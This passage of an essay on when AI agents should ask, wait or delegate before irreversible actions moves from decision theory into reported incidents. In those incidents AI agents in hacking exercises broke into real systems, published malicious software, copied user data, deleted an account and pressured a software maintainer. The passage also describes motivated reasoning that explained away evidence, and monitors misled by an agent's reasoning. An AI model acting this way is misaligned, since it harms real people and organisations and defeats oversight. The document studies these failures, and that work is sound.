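Pessimism doesn't solve the problem of the two doors either. In the theorem, an event is something the agent can identify from its own record of inputs and actions. Once the mentor has opened a closed door, doing so has a precedent. The staircase door has the same description, so the theorem gives no separate protection against opening it. A pessimistic robot might still avoid all closed doors if one of its models made them dangerous enough, but then it couldn't use the safe ones. Similarly, the office controller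 could protect against forgery only by also refusing the legitimate request.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

The agent in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) asks for help in a different way and aims to outperform its mentor. The danger it faces is a trap, a situation that permanently lowers the reward it can achieve. Kosoy points out that algorithms that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

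Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small probability of choosing the best action, but can otherwise be quite poor. If no action is a trap, an advisor who chooses at random would qualify.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It regularly picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent lets the advisor act for that step and learns from what the advisor does. It drops hypotheses whose probability becomes very low, so it needs less help over time.

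If we again ignore everything except the horizon, an agent that plans about a million steps ahead loses about 31,600 in reward and delegates only about 32 times. This loss is relative to the best possible policy, while the other two approaches guarantee only the mentor's level of performance.

The figure of 32 delegations depends on a short list of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who picks the best action a tenth of the time, the other factors in the bound raise it to about 12,000, not counting an unspecified constant. The same factors raise the bound on lost reward above the total reward available, so at this horizon that bound guarantees nothing unless the constant is small. The proof also requires finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent with enough time could then ask about every state, whereas real agents almost never see exactly the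 same situation twice.

### What waiting is worth

An agent without a mentor may still be able to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Someone who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but nobody can undo the development.

Suppose development brings 10 in the first year. After that, it brings either a gain of 60 or a loss of 40, with equal probability, depending on how much people come to value the wilderness. Developing now is worth 10 + 10 = 20 on average. Waiting gives up the first 10, but if the owner learns during the year which outcome to expect, she can develop only if it is the gain, for an average of 30.

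An owner who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at only 10, the average of the later results. Economists call the difference of 20 the quasi-option value, which the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting is right in the example because this value exceeds the 10 lost in the first year. If the first year of development brought more than 20, the owner should develop at once, despite the uncertainty. The argument does not assume that she dislikes risk.

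The argument requires the information to arrive while she waits. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information comes with time, whether or not anybody develops the land. A robot that waits in front of a closed door learns nothing about what is behind it, so delay helps only if the robot uses the time to look or ask.

An agent can also use resources to keep the option of checking information later. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) applies Arrow and Fisher's idea to an agent deciding whether to keep access to original records after summarising them. Keeping access is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than the expected benefit of the later checks the agent would choose to make. Suppose keeping access uses resources worth 1 unit, and there is a 10% chance that a later request will make checking the records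 worth 30 units, after subtracting the resources used by the check. Keeping access then gains 2 units on average.

### Asking before the agent commits itself

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a permanent mistake. An agent can cross a frozen patch in 10 steps or go around it in 20. Half the time, the ice breaks and the agent is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing takes 30 steps on average, so the agent should go around.

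Suppose a sign on the bank shows whether the ice will hold, and reading it takes 2 steps. The agent can then cross if the ice will hold and go around if it won't, for an average of 2 + 15 = 17 steps. If the sign were in the middle of the ice, the agent could fall through before reading it.

Chowdhury and colleagues built a planner that makes this kind of comparison. It simulates several possible outcomes of a plan, groups those that would look alike to the agent, and requires the same next actions for every outcome in a group, so the plan can't depend on the agent reacting to a difference it cannot see. The planner had the highest average success rate on nine simulated tasks. However, it learns which outcomes are permanent from recorded episodes that include failures, so some failures must happen before it can learn to avoid them.

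For language-model agents, the point of no return is often less obvious. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a necessary detail from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points during the work. They reason that an action already taken on a wrong assumption can't benefit from a later answer. If C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail, then

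value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The missing detail was either the goal, such as what to deliver, or an input, such as which data source to use.

| Missing detail and task | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
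| Input, tool use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, code repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway, but on these tasks the benefit at that point was only 0.03. Even very late answers helped on the code-repair tasks, which contradicts their claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than never asking. An agent can rewrite code, so fewer of its early actions may have been permanent. On a third set of tasks, modelled on office work, success rates were too low to show a clear effect of timing.

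When the three models, all now old, decided for themselves whether to ask on the office tasks, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent that asks late may also have already ruled out the remedies. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) warns that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later, so its harm includes everything that follows from it. For the same reason, Lin and colleagues think a confidence score at the last step comes too late to be useful.

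Other experiments suggest that outsiders should not rush to interrupt. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents often recover from their own errors within a few steps, sometimes before outside help could take effect. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studied a second model that criticises an agent during its work, which rescues some runs that would have failed and ruins some that would have succeeded. If 70% of runs would succeed anyway, interrupting all of them helps only if the share of failing runs rescued is more than 7/3 of the share of succeeding runs ruined. Even in favourable conditions, the gains were about one to three percentage points, and the paper advises against intervening in the first steps.

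This advice is consistent with asking early, because a critic that has only the agent's own record offers an opinion, while the users in Gulati and colleagues' experiment supplied a fact the agent lacked. An agent can also recover only while its error can be undone, as when it has misread a file and can read it again, but not when it has deleted the only copy.

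## Agents that treated live systems as tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, an AI agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched the records of about 141,000 test runs and found that some agents had left the practice network and broken into the systems of real organisations. It found one more case in a later search. Anthropic analysed the incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

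The instructions told every agent that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems the agent could or could not attack. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the agents alternated between reasoning and acting with no human messages in between.

| Model | How it described its target | What it did |
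|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a company's database |
| An internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Broke into an outside system, then stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, but part of the exercise | Took user data from a real company; in one run, deleted an account |
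| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Gained control of an outside system after failing to end its task |

### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed these incidents mainly to a "false belief" that everything within reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because it had relied on the models' stated reasoning, which Anthropic now thought was biased towards carrying on.

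Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the system clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of real systems by showing separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified only 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address whether the rest were real. The model could therefore have distinguished the real situation from a simulated one, and the fault was closer to the office controller's badly fitted rule than to a lack of information.

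Some of the difference between 79% and 1% may be reasonable, because the copies saw each result without the earlier context and designers of such exercises often add realistic details. But enough evidence should still overturn a strong initial belief. If an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each result is twice as likely on the real internet, then after seven independent results the odds are 128 to 99 that the internet is real. Actual results are not independent, since a good replica would imitate many signs at once, but Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and became less likely to acknowledge that they might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the run at many points to ask about this, and the share of answers that acknowledged the possibility fell from about 88% soon after the model chose its plan to 15% by action 250 and close to zero when it published the package.

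In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% without new evidence and added that its next step was only to register an account. At 5%, the attack is a bad choice if the harm to a real target would be more than 19 times the value of a successful attack in a simulation. At 1%, the harm would have to be more than 99 times that value. When Anthropic questioned the model in this way at other points, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

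Anthropic also edited the record and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model noted that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the practice network in about 45% of replays, the same as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

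When the last thing the model read was a message reminding it to stay within the exercise, it stopped in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gave it a kind of momentum.

It is less certain whether Mythos 5 internally represented the systems as real. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation. Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the tool can invent explanations.

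### An agent that checked and got the wrong answer

The internal research model did look for evidence. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while searching for the missing machine. It then ran tests to find out whether the internet was real and wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

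The model had mixed evidence about whether it was on the real internet. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast and a well-known public data store seemed to be missing. A separate copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the model put that share at 31% in its reasoning during the run. When Anthropic replayed the tests, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

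Good's theorem assumes that an agent interprets what it finds correctly, but this agent did not. Better evidence helped only partly. When every result in a replay clearly indicated that the system was real, the model never attacked it but always began searching for other targets that might be simulated.

The model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped, which Anthropic's July report treated as an encouraging sign. In the September replays, which started from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which makes the original stop look more like luck.

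Giving the model an acceptable way to stop worked better. Anthropic added a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for justified use. In replays that started when the target shut down, the model always used the command within four turns. In replays that started while it was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns 40% of the time.

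The instructions for the early version of Opus 4.6 already offered a command to end the task, but a configuration error kept it from working. The model first tried to end the task after accidentally making its target unreachable. It tried seven more times during the run, which also included the break-in.

### The deleted account

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions against the practice target, it found a real company with nearly the same name. It noted that the website was real and had 433 users, then copied their data and deleted one user's account.

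When Anthropic questioned the model at points during the attack, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that its own actions were authorised. On average, it estimated a 25% chance that the company had no connection to the exercise. That is high for an agent about to delete something, but the model questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

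The model already had some of the relevant information, because its instructions ruled out internet access and a live public website was therefore a sign that something had gone wrong. It could also have looked up who owned the site, but this probably would not have helped. When Anthropic added a registration record for an established business to the replays, the model still acted against the site in 67% of them, compared with 69% without the record. It had already accepted that the company was real, but it lacked a reason to doubt that it had permission. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the site without changing anything. A note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

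Nobody was available to answer questions during the run, but the model could still have left the site alone, or at least left its records unchanged. Finding a name did not require deleting any records, and leaving the account in place would have kept every later option open.

### Replays with the facts filled in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its testers had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attack failed, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures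 in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". In its first report on the incident, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the institute was uncertain how far the model had recognised that these people were real. The obvious test was to tell the model they were real and see whether it stopped.

During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that an attack would affect real people.

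They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, and ran 25 continuations for each, or 225 per model. Each continuation lasted up to 50 turns, and a simulator generated the results of the model's actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers also counted preparing an attack as continuing. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25 runs, though the researchers point out that such an order would normally come from the user or the system's instructions, not the model's own summary.

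The other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, but its size depended on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked after summaries for which they had said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

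The researchers also told the models to investigate the maintainer and report back. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the person was real. This test is hard to interpret because the environment was simulated, and it is unclear what the model should have inferred.

The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many real programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 stated more often that the maintainer was simulated as its attack continued. But another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs, and judged that the evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and towards a link in one.

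Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded this, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect. They also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its actions.

The payment agent could not tell a duplicate payment from a genuine one, so a query could improve its choice. Opus 4.7 was in a partly similar position, because it had not established whether it had permission and acted differently when it had evidence about that. Mythos 5 in the AISI replays already had the relevant facts and could state them when asked, but it disregarded them and would have disregarded anything more it learned by checking again.

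### Newer models

Both organisations built simulated exercises to test a wider range of models. Anthropic measured how often a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. AISI used 100 scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
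|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but neither organisation is sure why. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only after they wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In AISI's test, the newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were being tested on whether they act as intended, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it received were made up, so its 32% figure may not show what it would do on a real network.

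A low rate can also reflect a lack of opportunity. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the exercise. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8 hit its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate may be too low.

### Rewarding fewer questions

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second version's training left these out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

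Anthropic now thinks removing the impossible tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this general kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better). The effect of penalising questions is still unknown, because Anthropic introduced the penalty at the same time as it removed the impossible tasks.

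Counting how often an agent asks questions would not settle this either, because an agent may ask few questions when it has what it needs or when it is wrongly sure of itself, as Opus 4.7 was about its permission. Counting how often people interrupt an agent has a similar weakness. These agents ran uninterrupted for ten hours or more because nobody was monitoring them live.

Software can also make an agent check with the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a separate classifier can block an action before it happens. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action. Anthropic applied the classifier to the recorded incidents and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's, and only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that model's actions looked like ordinary steps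 in an exercise.

Another of Anthropic's monitors reads an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had the reasoning and about 50% when it did not, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. An agent's account of an action could similarly mislead a person asked to approve it.
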